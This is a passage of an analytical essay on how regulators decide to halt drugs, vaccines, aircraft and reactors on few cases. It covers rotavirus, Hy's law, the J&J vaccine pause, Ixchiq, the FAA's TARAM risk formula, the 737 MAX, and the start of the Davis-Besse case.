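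Two studies that did not depend on VAERS pointed the same way. In the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was about six times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjustment for age. This figure rested on one child, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, three infants became ill within a week of a dose, and the rate was again about six times New York's. The CDC said that neither study had enough cases to settle the question. Together, though, they had four first-week cases when the background rates imply about 0.7, which would happen by chance about once in 200 times. (This is a rough figure, since the vaccinated infants were younger than average and the risk varies with age.)

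On 16 July 1999, the CDC recommended postponing rotavirus vaccination until November, according to its *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. The agency would have more data within months, and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a temporary halt would do American children little harm.

The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. By the end of the year VAERS had about 100 confirmed cases, about 60 of them within a week of a dose. Hardly any infants had received the vaccine since July, so most of the cases had evidently gone unreported until the publicity. In 2001, Trudy Murphy and colleagues at the CDC estimated that the vaccine had caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and experts later settled on about one in 10,000. At that rate, the 10,054 infants vaccinated in the trials would have had about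 one extra case. The developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

The CDC was right about the side effect, but that doesn't mean permanent withdrawal was right. About four million babies are born in the United States each year. At a rate of one in 10,000, vaccinating all of them would cause about 400 bowel obstructions, few of them fatal with prompt treatment. Rotavirus was causing about 50,000 hospitalizations and 20 deaths there each year. Worldwide, it was killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year, and most poor countries had to wait many years for another vaccine.

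### Hy's law and injuries that need no large count

Regulators can act on far fewer cases when they recognise an early stage of a deadly injury. Hyman Zimmerman, an American liver specialist, noticed that at least 10% of patients died if they became jaundiced after a drug damaged their liver cells. The FDA turned his observation into a rule for clinical trials and named the rule Hy's law.

A Hy's law case has three features. First, the patient's blood has at least three times the normal upper limit of an enzyme that damaged liver cells release. Many drugs cause this harmlessly, because the liver has ample spare capacity. Second, bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears, is more than twice its upper limit, with no sign of a blocked bile duct to explain it. This means that too many cells have stopped working for the liver to do its job. Third, doctors can find no other explanation,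 such as viral hepatitis or another drug. The drug should also cause more of these enzyme rises than the comparison treatment does. FDA guidance from 2009 describes one such case in a trial programme as worrying and two as highly predictive of severe injury in wider use. As a rule of thumb, fatal or near-fatal injuries will be at least a tenth as common as Hy's law cases.

Suppose 3,000 people take a drug in trials. Two meet the definition and recover, and nobody dies of liver failure. By the rule of three, the absence of deaths shows only that the fatal rate is probably below one in 1,000. The two cases suggest a fatal rate of about one in 15,000, or 67 deaths among a million users. If that estimate is right, there was still an 82% chance of seeing no deaths in the trials, so their absence is only weak evidence that the drug is safe.

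The two cases distinguish between these possibilities much better. Suppose an undiagnosed illness imitates a Hy's law case in one trial patient in 100,000. Two cases among 3,000 patients are then about 600 times more likely if the drug causes them at the observed rate than if it causes none. This ratio overstates the evidence somewhat because the drug's rate was chosen to fit the data, but the difference is still large after allowing for that. A similar argument applied to the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, which its makers suspended in 2005 after a few patients developed a rare brain infection.

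Regulators passed over the warning with the diabetes drug troglitazone. Two of about 2,500 patients in its trials became jaundiced and recovered. The rule of thumb implies about one severe injury per 12,500 users, or about 150 among the nearly two million Americans who took the drug after its approval in 1997. The FDA had received reports of roughly 90 cases of liver failure by the time the manufacturer withdrew it in 2000, and doctors had surely not reported every case.

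Hy's law works because doctors already understand how the early injury leads to the fatal one, so it can't help with an unfamiliar injury. It also depends on the third condition, since one missed case of hepatitis could end the development of a good drug.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. According to the FDA, VAERS had six reports of an unusual illness among recipients of more than 6.8 million doses. Each patient had a clot in the large veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

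Brain clots alone would have been weak evidence. Published estimates of their frequency vary widely, but if they affect about one adult in 100,000 a year, doctors would expect two or three cases within two weeks of that many doses. Brain clots with low platelets are much rarer. European doctors had recently described this combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses a modified adenovirus, and the CDC knew of no such case after either of the two mRNA vaccines in American use. Because the agencies already knew of the pattern from a related product, a small number of reports was enough, as with a Hy's law case.

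The agencies also had reason to act quickly because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which patients with this illness should not receive. During the pause, the agencies contacted doctors to explain how to recognise and treat the illness.

The pause lasted ten days. By its end, VAERS had 15 confirmed cases of clots with low platelets from 7.98 million doses, according to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). Three of the patients had died and four were still in intensive care. The rate had risen from 0.9 to 1.9 cases per million doses. The agencies were now also counting clots elsewhere in the body, but 12 of the 15 patients had brain clots, so the broader definition explains only part of the rise. Symptoms took six to 15 days to appear, and some people vaccinated before the pause fell ill only after it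 began. Publicity probably helped doctors identify other cases.

The average also combined groups with very different rates. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50. The rate was seven cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49, nearly 12 among women in their thirties, and 0.9 among older women.

The CDC's advisory committee compared these risks with the harm the vaccine would prevent. In a model of the next six months, vaccinating all adults at half the earlier pace would cause about 26 cases of the clotting illness and prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19. The balance was much less favorable for young women. Over one month, a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths, and cause seven clotting cases. For women aged 50 and over, a million doses would prevent 394 deaths and cause one clotting case.

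Both calculations compared the vaccine with no vaccine. A young woman who could get an mRNA vaccine the same week had little reason to accept the extra risk. The committee nevertheless voted 10 to 4 to resume use in all adults, with a warning, partly because the vaccine needs only one dose and keeps in an ordinary refrigerator, so it could reach people the others couldn't. According to MacNeil and colleagues, the four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

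The same model's assumptions imply that about a million people would have received the vaccine in those ten days. If none of them ever got any vaccine, the pause led to between 65 and 160 deaths and prevented about three clotting cases. If they got another vaccine, or the same one ten days later, it led to far fewer deaths. The strongest defense of the pause therefore assumes that most people found another dose, and rests on what the agencies learned and the warning to doctors.

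Whether they did depends partly on how the pause affected public confidence. In a survey that April by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 46% of American adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each mRNA vaccine. That gap suggests that the pause mostly damaged confidence in the one vaccine. Vaccination nationwide peaked in mid-April at more than three million doses a day and then declined. But many of the keenest people had already had their doses by then, so the timing alone can't show that the pause caused the decline. About seven million more people received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over the next six months, fewer than the 9.8 million the committee had assumed in its model. The shortfall is hard to attribute because contamination at a factory in Baltimore also limited the supply.

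The agencies kept counting cases, and their view of the vaccine worsened. In December 2021 the CDC's advisers recommended the mRNA vaccines over it. By March 2022 the agencies had confirmed 60 cases, or about 3.2 per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. That May the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another one. Alternatives were plentiful by then, so the vaccine's benefit, which had been large in April 2021, had mostly disappeared. The FDA ended the vaccine's authorization in June 2023 at the company's request.

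### Varenicline, a warning that did not hold up

Individual reports are much harder to judge when the illness is common among a drug's users anyway. Varenicline, which Pfizer sells in the United States as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. Soon after the FDA approved it in 2006, doctors and patients began reporting depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. In 2009 the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

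Smokers have more mental illness than other people, and nicotine withdrawal causes irritability and low mood. Both can inflate varenicline's proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares it with drugs whose users mostly aren't giving up smoking. News coverage of violent incidents probably prompted more reports. Any method based on reports could therefore have produced a strong signal even if the drug were harmless.

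The FDA required a trial to find out. In the trial, called EAGLES, researchers randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness, to varenicline, the drug bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Everyone was trying to stop smoking, so withdrawal affected all four groups. Robert Anthenelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that, among participants without a psychiatric history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had one of the serious psychiatric events the researchers counted, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with such a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with a true increase of up to about 3.6 percentage points.

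The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016 and kept a less prominent one. EAGLES showed that a large psychiatric effect from varenicline was very unlikely, though it didn't prove that the drug never causes psychiatric harm. The participants on varenicline were also the most likely to stop smoking. For seven years the warning had discouraged people from using an effective treatment for smoking, which kills a large share of those who don't quit.

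Random assignment can also reveal a danger that reports miss. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that individual cases attracted little suspicion.

### Elevidys and Ixchiq

Two recent American halts involved products with short records, so regulators had much less evidence of success to weigh against a few bad outcomes. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a gene therapy that uses a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment, and in June 2025 the company stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who couldn't walk. An adult then died in a trial of a related therapy that used the same type of virus. According to the FDA, he had raised liver enzymes, went into hospital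 within two months of treatment and died 80 days after it.

In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, including those for boys who could still walk. The company refused but paused them within days, as AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reported. The agency had also learned of an eight-year-old boy's death in Brazil. After American and Brazilian investigators concluded that the therapy hadn't caused it, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

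The wider halt thus depended partly on whether one death should be counted. The two patients who died from Elevidys itself were both boys who couldn't walk. Such boys tend to be older and heavier, and they receive more virus because doctors set the dose by weight. That could plausibly raise their risk, but two deaths can't establish that the drug is safe for patients who can walk.

In November 2025 the FDA (2025) added a boxed warning about liver failure to Elevidys and limited its approved use to patients who can walk. It also required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. Even if none of them died, the fatal rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three. The FDA can learn more from the study's blood tests, since liver injury is more common than liver failure and often precedes it. Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, although *Sarepta, in search of a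 turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) described declining sales.

Valneva's vaccine Ixchiq contains a weakened form of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain. The FDA approved it in November 2023 because it produced antibodies that would probably protect people, and required later studies to confirm the protection. There had been some warning in the trials before approval, when two vaccinated people were hospitalized with severe reactions resembling chikungunya and no placebo recipient had such a reaction, according to the FDA.

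In May 2025 the FDA and CDC recommended pausing use in people aged 60 and over while they investigated serious reactions. On 6 August the FDA approved a stricter label. Sixteen days later it suspended the licence under a rule for vaccines and similar products that lets the director of the responsible FDA centre act without the Secretary. In its letter to Valneva, the FDA (2025) based the decision on four new reports of serious reactions and what it already knew.

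The new reports brought the total to 32 serious cases from about 53,400 doses, with 21 people in hospital and three deaths. In *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, the centre's director, Prasad, gave particular weight to a 55-year-old man with symptoms of meningitis or encephalitis, because his case showed that the danger wasn't confined to the elderly. But his case added little, because the agency already had six reports from people under 65 and had judged five of them consistent with a chikungunya-like illness. The strongest evidence was that laboratories had earlier found the vaccine strain of the virus in five patients, one of whom died. This made the vaccine a nearly certain cause in those cases, without any comparison of rates.

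The balance of benefits and risks was less clear than the memorandum suggests. Prasad cites an estimate that, for a six-month stay in a severe outbreak, 100,000 doses given to people aged 12 to 64 would prevent 41 hospital admissions and cause 485 serious adverse events. But the memorandum's VAERS reports work out at only about 21 serious events per 100,000 doses for people under 65. For people aged 65 and over, the estimate was 220 prevented admissions and 250 serious events, while the reports work out at about 136 events. If VAERS had received every case, the benefits would have appeared to outweigh the risks for long stays in both age groups. The risks would be greater if doctors reported fewer than about half of the cases in younger people, or about 60% in older people, and under-reporting on that scale is common. For trips of up to four weeks, the risks were greater on either set of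 figures.

These estimates also assumed that the vaccine was 97% effective, which nobody had shown directly. Ixchiq had no long record of preventing illness that could have offset some of the reactions.

The FDA later put Valneva's remaining US trials on hold after another serious case abroad, and the company withdrew its applications in January 2026, as ContagionLive's *Valneva Withdraws its IND and BLA for its Chikungunya Vaccine* (2026) reported. When the FDA (2026) revoked the licence at Valneva's request on 29 January, it also released the company from its outstanding studies. One was a randomized trial that would have vaccinated at least 10,000 people in a country where chikungunya is common and measured the vaccine's protection and the rate of severe reactions.

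Britain withdrew its approval in October 2026. MHRA's *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine* (2026), a notice from the country's medicines regulator, says this was because the benefits for British travellers no longer outweighed the risks, and recommends alternatives, including another chikungunya vaccine. Valneva (2026) said the decision rested on safety data that were already known, and that its licences in the European Union, Canada and Brazil were unaffected. Regulators who agree about the side effect can still reach different decisions from the same reports, because a Brazilian who lives with repeated outbreaks has more to gain from the vaccine than a British tourist on a two-week holiday.

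## Turning an aircraft fault into an expected number of deaths

Aviation regulators often have to judge a fault, such as a crack in a wing, before it has hurt anyone. The FAA's engineers therefore estimate how many people the fault would kill if nobody corrected it. For airliners and other large aircraft, they use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Before the first TARAM handbook came out in 2011, the FAA relied mostly on engineering judgment for faults outside the engines.

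*FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (Dickstein, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the agency had drafted a replacement for its 2011 handbook. The draft is titled *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, and its issue date is still blank. By 28 September 2026, the FAA's web page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* no longer listed any drafts, so the comment period is over. The agency does not appear to have announced a final version, and the 2011 handbook is probably still in force.

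### The formula and its guidelines

For a fault that occurs at a constant rate, the expected number of deaths is

F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

F is how often the fault occurs per flight hour, U is the number of hours each aircraft flies per day, N is the number of aircraft, and T is the number of days they will keep flying with the fault. Multiplying these four gives the expected number of occurrences. CP, the conditional probability, is the chance that one occurrence leads to a particular outcome, such as an uncontrolled crash. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the share of occupants killed in past outcomes of that kind, and EO is the number of people the aircraft can carry.

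Parts that wear out need a different first step, because an old part is more likely to fail than a new one. Engineers forecast how many aircraft will develop the defect, given each one's age, and multiply that number by the chance that nobody notices it in time. The rest of the formula stays the same.

The FAA wants every input to be a best estimate. If a fault has never occurred, engineers may set F at 0.693 divided by the hours flown, the rate that would give a 50% chance of seeing no faults in that time. This is less than a quarter of the upper bound from the rule of three. The FAA warns against deliberately cautious figures because they can make a fault look dangerous when it isn't and draw limited staff away from worse ones. That concern is reasonable for an agency that has to rank hundreds of faults, but using best estimates leaves no safety margin if one of the inputs is badly wrong.

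For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, engineers leave out EO and calculate "weighted events", in which a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills half counts as 0.5. The fleet guideline is 3 expected deaths for large aircraft and 0.02 weighted events for small ones, which are equivalent for an aircraft carrying 150 people. If the FAA used the 3-death guideline for every aircraft, a fault on a 50-seater could be three times as likely to cause a crash as the 0.02 guideline allows.

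Fleet risk rises with the number of aircraft, so a very dangerous fault in only a few aircraft might stay under the guideline. Engineers therefore also calculate the risk to one person per flight hour, which is F × CP × FIR. If they can identify flights with above-average risk and expect at least ten of them, they use the risk for those flights.

| What engineers estimate | Guideline in the draft | What a higher figure means |
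|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if nobody requires a fix | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | The fault is probably a safety issue that needs a mandatory fix |
| Individual risk if nobody requires a fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | The same |
| Fleet risk while operators carry out the fix | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | The repair schedule is too slow |
| The same, after a first catastrophic airline accident | 1 death, or 0.0067 weighted events | The first response is too slow or too weak |
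| Individual risk during the fix | 1 in a million per flight hour | Consider urgent action and keep passenger flights to a minimum |
| Individual risk during the fix | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | No commercial passenger flights for any period |

For a pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year, the three individual guidelines correspond to yearly chances of death of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. For 150-seat aircraft, the fleet guideline of 3 expected deaths usually means roughly a one in 50 chance of a crash that kills everyone on board.

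Only the last line in the table comes close to an automatic halt, and it is still guidance. The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board makes the decision. The board may consider how much it trusts the figures, but the agency expects it to put risk first.

### Nine short circuits and one guess

The draft includes a worked example about an imaginary airliner, the ACME 10P, which carries 78 people including crew. A capacitor in an entertainment control unit above the cabin ceiling short-circuited, producing smoke and sparks. The FAA engineer found eight earlier cases. In one of the nine cases, the failure burned through a container meant to stop fire from spreading. Nothing else caught fire, and no aircraft crashed.

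The fleet had nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours, or about one per million hours. The manufacturer expected an average of 335 aircraft to fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, which is about 8.5 million more hours. At the same rate, there should be about 8.8 more short circuits in that time.

The engineer then estimated the chance that a short circuit would lead to a crash. One in nine short circuits had burned through the container. After talking to senior colleagues, the engineer assumed that one burn-through in 20 would start a fire the crew couldn't control, and that nine in ten of those fires would bring the aircraft down. Multiplying these gives a 0.005 chance of a crash per short circuit, and multiplying that by the expected number of short circuits gives about 0.044 expected crashes. Past crashes of this kind killed 68% of the people on board, so the result was 0.03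 weighted events.

This is above the guideline of 0.02, so in the example the FAA should require a fix. The case is not an emergency, because the individual risk is about 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, nearly 30 times below its guideline. The agency can therefore propose the directive and take public comments in the normal way.

The conclusion depends on the guess that one burn-through in 20 starts an uncontrollable fire. If the true figure is below one in 30, the fault is under the guideline. At one in 40, for example, the result falls to 0.015. Nobody had seen such a fire, and an engineer probably could not tell one in 20 from one in 40 by judgment alone.

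The draft's worksheet for this example gives a third figure, one in four. That would make the result 0.15, more than seven times the guideline. The worksheet's later entries mostly match one in 20, so the FAA may have changed the assumption and missed a line. Another entry gives the agency 400 days before the risk during the repair reaches the guideline, but the formula gives at least 13 years.

The nine short circuits also provide less information than they seem to. The calculation multiplies nine events by a one in nine chance of burn-through, so the nines cancel and leave one burn-through in 8.64 million hours. The aircraft will fly about as many hours in future as they have in the past, so the formula in effect predicts one more burn-through and then relies on a guess about what will happen. A single event is a weak basis for a rate, and with 95% confidence, the expected number of burn-throughs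 in that many hours could be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6. Even if the one in 20 figure is exactly right, the result could be anywhere from less than 0.001 to about 0.17 weighted events.

The FAA advises engineers to check their inputs by using them to predict the past. The inputs in this example predict 0.045 crashes, which fits the record of none. But a guess of one in four would predict only about 0.23 crashes, and one in two would predict 0.45, so those guesses also fit the record fairly well. In its advice on worn parts, the agency suggests that an estimate is probably too cautious if it predicts more than half an accident where none has happened. Almost any guess an engineer was likely to make would pass that test.

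A second example in the draft has a similar weakness and a more serious inconsistency. Ground staff notice fuel leaks on three old freighters and find fatigue cracks in the wings. The engineer forecasts that, if nobody found the cracks, 3.2 of the fleet's 53 aircraft would, before retirement, develop damage severe enough to cause a crash, and assumes that staff would miss one crack in 20. This gives 0.16 weighted events, well above the guideline. The figure for the repair period is 0.035, and the example treats the repair schedule as acceptable because it uses a guideline of 0.04. The guideline in the draft's main table is 0.02, which would make the schedule too slow.

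### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made the aircraft's nose appear too high, so software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had approved Boeing's request to remove it from their manual.

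On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a false sensor reading could make the aircraft dive and possibly hit the ground, and directing crews to existing procedures (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). Pilots were to look for listed symptoms and then follow the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, the movable surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. The directive left F unchanged, since the sensor could still fail and the software would still respond. It was an interim measure that relied on pilots to lower CP, the chance that a failure would end in a crash.

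FAA engineers completed a risk analysis on 3 December. FlightGlobal reported that they expected the fault, if uncorrected, to cause 15 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet that would eventually number 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that 1% of crews would fail to carry out the directive. The two actual crashes killed an average of 173 people on board. At that rate, 15 crashes would kill about 2,600 people, compared with a guideline of 3.

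The FAA let the MAX keep flying while it and Boeing worked on new software. The estimated 15 crashes were spread over decades and over thousands of aircraft that Boeing hadn't built yet, so the risk over a few months was much smaller. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, for example, the estimate would amount to one crash in about 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019, and a fleet of that size would have one crash in 25 years on average. The chance of a crash in the 14 weeks after the analysis would have been about 1%.

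Boeing had to fix the software even if crews almost always handled the malfunction correctly. If 1% of crews failed, 15 crashes imply 1,500 malfunctions over the life of the fleet. If only one crew in 10,000 failed, the expected toll would be 0.15 crashes and about 26 deaths, still far above the guideline. The crew failure rate did, however, almost entirely determine whether the aircraft could safely fly until the fix was ready. If half of all crews failed, the 387 aircraft would have about two crashes a year.

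The evidence for 1% was thin. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, on consecutive flights of the same aircraft. The first landed safely and the second crashed. Neither had seen the directive, so it was reasonable to expect later crews to do better, but the FAA had no measurements of how much better. Based on Boeing's deliveries, the MAX had probably flown about 150 aircraft-years when the first one crashed. One crash can't establish a rate, but the estimate implied that the true rate was now about 60 times lower than one crash per 150 aircraft-years, mostly because of a warning and a checklist.

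On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again responded to a false sensor reading. A second crash so soon was about 40 times more likely if half of all crews failed than if 1% did, so it was strong evidence against the FAA's assumption. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union the day after, and the FAA on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). The agency and other investigators later identified seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes.

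### The FAA's defence and its critics

Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, said the December analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. The agency told FlightGlobal that it uses several such tools. Another TARAM analysis had supported the November directive, and one completed on 12 March supported the grounding. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance to pilots sufficient until the new software was ready.

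These answers show that the FAA followed its process, but not that the 1% figure was sound, and the content of the directive made the figure less sound. An early draft of the directive mentioned MCAS, but the FAA removed the reference. Dickson explained that the system's role in the crash was still unclear, and that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots who needed to react to the runaway stabilizer without diagnosing it first.

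The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure rejected this explanation in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They headed their account of the risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety" and accused the FAA of depriving pilots of important information. They quoted Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force and an expert on how people operate machines. She objected that the symptoms of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, that the symptoms listed in the directive weren't specific to MCAS, and that the directive required no training. If she was right, pilots would take longer to recognise the fault, and the directive made the success rate the FAA had assumed harder to achieve.

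Under pressure from its customers, Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive. Many pilots therefore knew about MCAS well before the second crash, which weakens the argument that naming it in the directive would have prevented that crash. Endsley's point about training is harder to answer.

The Transportation Department's inspector general also reviewed the FAA's decisions. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. A later review covered the three days between the second crash and the grounding. The FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but the data were not detailed enough to compare with Lion Air, and some early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not be responsible (Airlinerwatch, 2023).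 The inspector general concluded that officials had been waiting for better data and had not overruled staff who wanted to ground the aircraft, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

Waiting for data can be sensible when the existing estimate is sound. Here, the crash was evidence that the estimate was wrong, and nobody could confidently calculate the risk of a few more days of flying. The inspector general asked the FAA to document how it makes such decisions in future and to check whether its numerical guidelines still met its needs, according to HSToday. The FAA agreed to all seven recommendations.

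### What the 2022 review found missing

Congress also ordered an outside study of TARAM. In the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a committee found that neither the handbook nor the FAA order behind it explained how decision-makers should account for uncertainty. Engineers gave the review board a single number for each risk. The committee wanted them to carry the uncertainty in each input through the calculation and report a range alongside the average.

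In the short-circuit example, suppose engineers think that one in 10, one in 20 and one in 40 are equally plausible chances of an uncontrollable fire. These give 0.06, 0.03 and 0.015 weighted events. The average is 0.035, higher than the 0.03 from the middle guess, and the fault has a two in three chance of exceeding the guideline. A board that saw only 0.03 would not know how easily the answer could change. For the MAX, the board would have seen from a range that the danger in the next few months could be 50 times higher than the central estimate if pilots did much worse than expected.

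The committee also recommended more systematic modelling of how a fault leads to an accident. It called TARAM an "initial attempt" at this, and the FAA told the committee that it welcomed suggestions, according to the National Academies. The method was also hard for outsiders to examine because the handbook was the only published national guidance. FLYING Magazine counted 13 recommendations, with deadlines of six to 18 months. The draft handbook came out more than two years later.

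The draft partly addresses the main criticism. The FAA now recommends a sensitivity study whenever engineers have relied on judgment, particularly if the uncertainty is high, the outcome is severe or the result is more than two-thirds of the guideline. In a sensitivity study, engineers repeat the calculation with a high and a low value for a doubtful input. The FAA suggests varying human reliability, among other inputs. Engineers must also describe in words how confident they are.

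But the sensitivity study is optional, and the FAA advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs and to avoid setting every doubtful input to its worst value at once. That advice has some merit, since several worst cases rarely coincide. The committee recommended a full analysis that weighs each combination of inputs by its probability, but the draft doesn't require one. It also gives the board no rule for a fault whose range crosses the guideline. The short-circuit example is such a fault, and it has no sensitivity study.

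The stricter guideline after a first catastrophic accident could make more difference. Under it, the initial response should keep expected deaths to 1 instead of 3 while operators wait for a fix meant to prevent a second such accident on a passenger flight. On the rough figures above, the MAX fleet was accumulating about seven expected deaths a year, even if only 1% of crews failed. At that rate, it would have reached 3 in about five months and 1 in about seven weeks. Counting from the December analysis, the fleet would have exceeded the stricter guideline in late January 2019, more than six weeks before the second crash.

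That would not have forced the FAA to ground the aircraft. The agency could have required simulator training or argued that the true risk was lower, but it would have had to explain why several more months of flying were acceptable. The stricter line also provides some protection against a wrong estimate in the safety model, because one catastrophic accident is often the first sign of such an error.

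### Two precautionary halts in late 2025

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have since acted quickly after very few events, as the FAA did in 2013 when it grounded the Boeing 787 over its batteries. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue suddenly pitched down on its way from Cancún to Newark. At least 15 people went to hospital, but nobody died. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, and EASA required the fix, in most cases before the aircraft's next passenger flight.

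Most of the aircraft needed an earlier version of the software reinstalled, which took two or three hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still waiting for a fix. With a fleet this large, regulators didn't need a precise estimate to justify the halt. If the fault recurred once a year across all 6,000 aircraft, and one recurrence in 50 led to a crash that killed 180 people, it would cause an expected 3.6 deaths a year. At three hours per aircraft, the fleet lost about 18,000 aircraft-hours, equivalent to grounding two aircraft for a year.

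The other halt followed a crash on 4 November 2025, when the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter and the pylon attaching it to the wing came off during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. Four days later, the FAA banned further MD-11 flights until operators had inspected the aircraft and corrected any problems by a method the agency approved. The FAA did not yet know why the engine had come off, but it judged that the same condition was likely in other aircraft of the same design. It soon extended the ban to the closely related DC-10. In 1979, a DC-10 had lost an engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died.

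UPS and FedEx had about 50 MD-11s between them. Grounding them for a month meant about four aircraft-years of lost service, already twice the loss from the A320 halt, and no quick repair could end the grounding. UPS retired its MD-11s within months. Still, freight companies could move some of the cargo on other aircraft, and the possible harm was large. The FAA's fatal injury ratio counts deaths on the ground but divides by the number of people on board, so this crash on its own would have a ratio of 5.

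FLYING Magazine's *Aviation Safety* section reported that, at a hearing on the crash, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board concentrated on a spherical bearing that may have weakened the pylon. In 2011 Boeing had told operators about four failures of this bearing on three aircraft, and had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight. In the FAA's formula, this means Boeing knew that F was above zero but took CP to be close to zero. If CP is zero, the expected number of deaths is zero however many bearings fail.

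## Deciding whether to shut down a reactor

In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor, on Lake Erie in Ohio, keep running partly because the agency's staff thought a dangerous fault was harmless. Boeing's engineers made the same mistake with the MD-11 bearing.

Water under high pressure cools the fuel in the Davis-Besse reactor. A steel lid six inches thick, called the vessel head, closes the top of the vessel that holds both. In 2001, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through the head and contained the control rods, which operators use to control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle broke off, water would escape through the hole, and emergency systems would have to keep the fuel cool. If those systems failed, the fuel would probably melt.

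### Cracks elsewhere and rust at Davis-Besse

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks running around several nozzles. Engineers had known for years that these nozzles could crack lengthwise, but a crack around the circumference is more dangerous because it can make a nozzle snap off. In August, the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A proper inspection required shutting down the reactor. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

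The condition of similar plants suggested that Davis-Besse had cracked and leaking nozzles. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Davis-Besse itself also showed signs of a leak. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction and can corrode steel. Before 1998, workers seldom had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times. Radiation monitor filters that normally lasted a month clogged repeatedly, and some contained rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head.

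The reactor's unexplained water loss had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, well below the NRC's limit of one gallon. FirstEnergy later estimated that the most damaging leak was only 0.025 gallons a minute. A stricter rule banned any leak through the vessel and required operators to shut down within 36 hours of finding one, but they could not reliably find a leak that small while the reactor was running.

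### The order the NRC drafted and dropped

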